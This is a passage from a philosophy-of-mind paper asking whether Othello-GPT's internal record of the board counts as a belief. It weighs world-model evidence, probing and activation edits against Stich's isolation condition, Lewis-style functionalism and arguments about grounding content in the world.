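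Not every failure to learn something new is evidence of isolation. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems with the same map of six locations and the same method for finding routes. Both answer every question about the map correctly. They then receive reports on all 15 possible connections in a new environment. One draws a new map and the other keeps its old one, a difference that no question about the original map could have revealed.

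Wu applies the distinction to Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello experiments support the view that language models build world models. The experiments show that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it, but not that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. It does not need this further ability to use the representation it already has. Wu also insists on specifying which system has an ability and under what conditions. When researchers fine-tune Othello-GPT to count discs, they change its weights, so the results are only indirect evidence of what the original network could do.

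On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property only if it can derive that property from its internal model by a procedure of its own. A probe that a researcher trains later does not count, because it is not part of the system. The original Othello-GPT can derive the legal moves, because its later layers do so whenever it runs. It may contain enough information to determine which player has more discs, but it has no procedure for working this out.

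This supports calling the record subdoxastic, but the record may be less isolated than it seems. Stich's examples all come from people who have many other beliefs, and the information that produces depth in a pattern of dots is subdoxastic because it is isolated from those beliefs. Othello-GPT has no beliefs about Toronto or grammar from which its record could be isolated. Within the game, the state of one disc combines with the states of others to make a move legal. A network trained on two sets of rules also combines its record of the board with an estimate of which rules apply.

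A defender of Stich's condition can answer that a state that can combine with so few others is not a belief, and that very simple systems have only subdoxastic states. This answer is consistent, but it makes belief depend on how much else a system represents. The same record of a disc could become a belief if researchers gave the model knowledge of other subjects, even if the record's causes and its effects on moves stayed the same.

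Followers of Lewis count links to other beliefs as part of the role of belief, and the board representation fills that part only within a very narrow area. Interpretationists do not care whether an internal state is isolated, but they would notice that the network's behaviour involves only moves. In language models, editing the link between a person and a country can change an answer about a colour several steps later, so Stich's objection is weaker for bound pairs than for the board.

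Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis holds that deep learning systems, even large ones, often understand something about their subject, but only in fragments that work locally and that few general principles unify. The many local rules in Othello-GPT seem to fit this description. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such rules may make the network's behaviour look less psychological. This matters less if the rules share one record of the board, as they seem to do.

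### Is the content about a board or about move sequences?

A sceptic could reject our assumption that the record is about a board and say that it represents only patterns in lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which allows some sequences and forbids others. They doubt that learning these rules is enough to show that a model can represent physical processes.

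A match in structure does not settle whether these states are beliefs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent the asteroids. For a structure to represent something, the system's processing must be sensitive to that structure, and the system's success must depend on how well the structure matches the thing represented.

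The same conditions apply to Othello, which Williams does not discuss. Editing the network's record of a disc changes the moves it predicts, and an incorrect record leads it to predict moves that are illegal in the real game. It is less clear that the network uses the layout of the board. Beckmann and Queloz found that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie close together when projected onto two dimensions, but they did not test whether the network relies on this arrangement. Li and colleagues had found a weaker version of the arrangement even when they trained probes on random projections of the moves, so the method may produce some of it.

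Williams also describes how a language model's states could match the world as a side effect of representing which words occur together. These patterns might resemble facts about the world because people write about it. To test which structure the model represents, researchers could edit its activations to match the word patterns more closely, then edit them to match the world more closely, and see which edit improves its predictions more. Capital cities might make a good test, because texts may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital.

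This test would be very difficult to run on the random-game network. If *n* moves are legal, the training games give each of them the same probability:

> *P*(next move | earlier moves) = 1/*n* if the move is legal, and 0 otherwise

The earlier moves affect this probability only by determining the board and whose turn it is. There is no equivalent of the Sydney example, in which the usual pattern in the text differs from the fact. Human championship games do contain such differences, since a legal move can be very unlikely, but the network trained on them represents the board less accurately.

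The successful edits towards unreachable boards would be surprising if the record simply classified whole sequences that the network had learned to continue. A sceptic could answer that the network represents separate features of a sequence, such as who last captured each square, and can combine them in new ways. But these features would then have the same structure as a board and the same effects on legal moves. The two interpretations would barely differ, since a game of Othello has a position even when people play it by calling out moves, without a physical board.

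Some content would remain undetermined. If we rotate the Othello board by 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same and every legal game becomes another legal game. For example, the opening C5 becomes F4. The network therefore could not learn from lists of moves which side of a physical board is the top. Freeborn calls the stable connections between a model and its subject "bridge principles", and these can include conventions such as the names of squares. People supply this convention for Othello-GPT. If we count it as part of the system, the record can be about particular squares on a real board. In the network alone, the record seems to represent only a pattern of relations that a real board shares.

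Another objection is that language models have no contact with the things their texts describe. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that intercepts messages between two islands and learns to imitate them without ever encountering what they describe, seemingly without being able to know what a coconut is. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that text about cats can be traced back to cats, and that a thing need not directly cause its representation. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Othello is similar, because the moves determine both the position in the game and the network's record of it.

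Contact with real boards also seems to matter less than the objection suggests. The network trained on random games generated by a program has a more accurate record of the board than the network trained on championship games played by people.

Statements about Alice and France are different because they can be false. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but most people haven't heard yet. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to state facts, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks training on text alone gives the model the task of prediction, because it rewards likely words. Later training on human ratings can reward true answers, which further encourages the model to develop states that match the world.

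A model trained only on text may still represent more than words. To predict what someone with poor geography would write, it might first work out the right answer and then adjust it. Williams cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed models' representations of cities away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming each city's country. But the researchers did not compare this with the effect of editing representations of word use, so the result does not rule out the rival explanation that the models represent only patterns of word use.

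On Lewis's approach, the record has whatever content best fits its causes and effects. A follower of Lewis could accept that the record is about an Othello position and leave open whether that position is on a physical board. Interpretationists would also describe the record in terms of the game, because this is the simplest way to make sense of the model's predictions. Someone who thinks content requires contact with the world, or training that rewards truth, could deny that the record is about any real board.

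### How much of the role is enough?

Lewis held that a state can be a belief even if it fills the role of belief imperfectly. A functionalist should therefore not deny that a representation of the board is a belief just because it gets 1% of squares wrong.

A missing desire is a bigger departure. Suppose the story Lewis's detective tells is correct about X and Y, but nobody in the house resembles Z. The statement that X gave Z a lead pipe is then false, but the guests might still identify X as Plum if the rest of the story fits Plum and nobody else. Similarly, a functionalist could identify a belief in a system without desires if enough of its other causes and effects were right. In the two-line theory about rain, however, a state that never combines with a desire fits only half of the definition. How much of the definition it fits in the full theory depends on how many platitudes about belief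 also involve desire, and a great many of those about action do.

Counting states that only partly fill the role of belief as beliefs might seem to make belief too common. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions for representation to some degree, but reply that language models meet them to a much higher degree and that there may be no exact point at which a system meets them well enough. This is a reasonable defence of treating representation as a matter of degree, and a functionalist can say the same about belief. But it gives no reason to draw the line between the vacuum cleaner and Othello-GPT rather than below both or above both.

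Stricter philosophers can avoid this problem by making one condition essential, such as Helton's requirement that beliefs be open to revision, but they then have to explain why that condition matters so much. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the worry that a language model cannot revise anything after training because its weights no longer change. They answer that its activations still change in response to new text. On their view, Helton's argument may exclude beliefs stored in the weights while allowing beliefs in the activations. Othello-GPT's record of the board is in its activations and changes with every move, so it meets this requirement more easily than a fact about Paris stored in the weights.

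Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that there may be no definite answer to whether our concept of belief applies to systems so unlike us, in which case we might do better to design new concepts. Wu more modestly recommends stating exactly which abilities the evidence supports. For example, someone who says that Othello-GPT believes there is a white disc on D5 could add that it uses this information to predict moves, but nobody has shown it using the information to pursue different goals.
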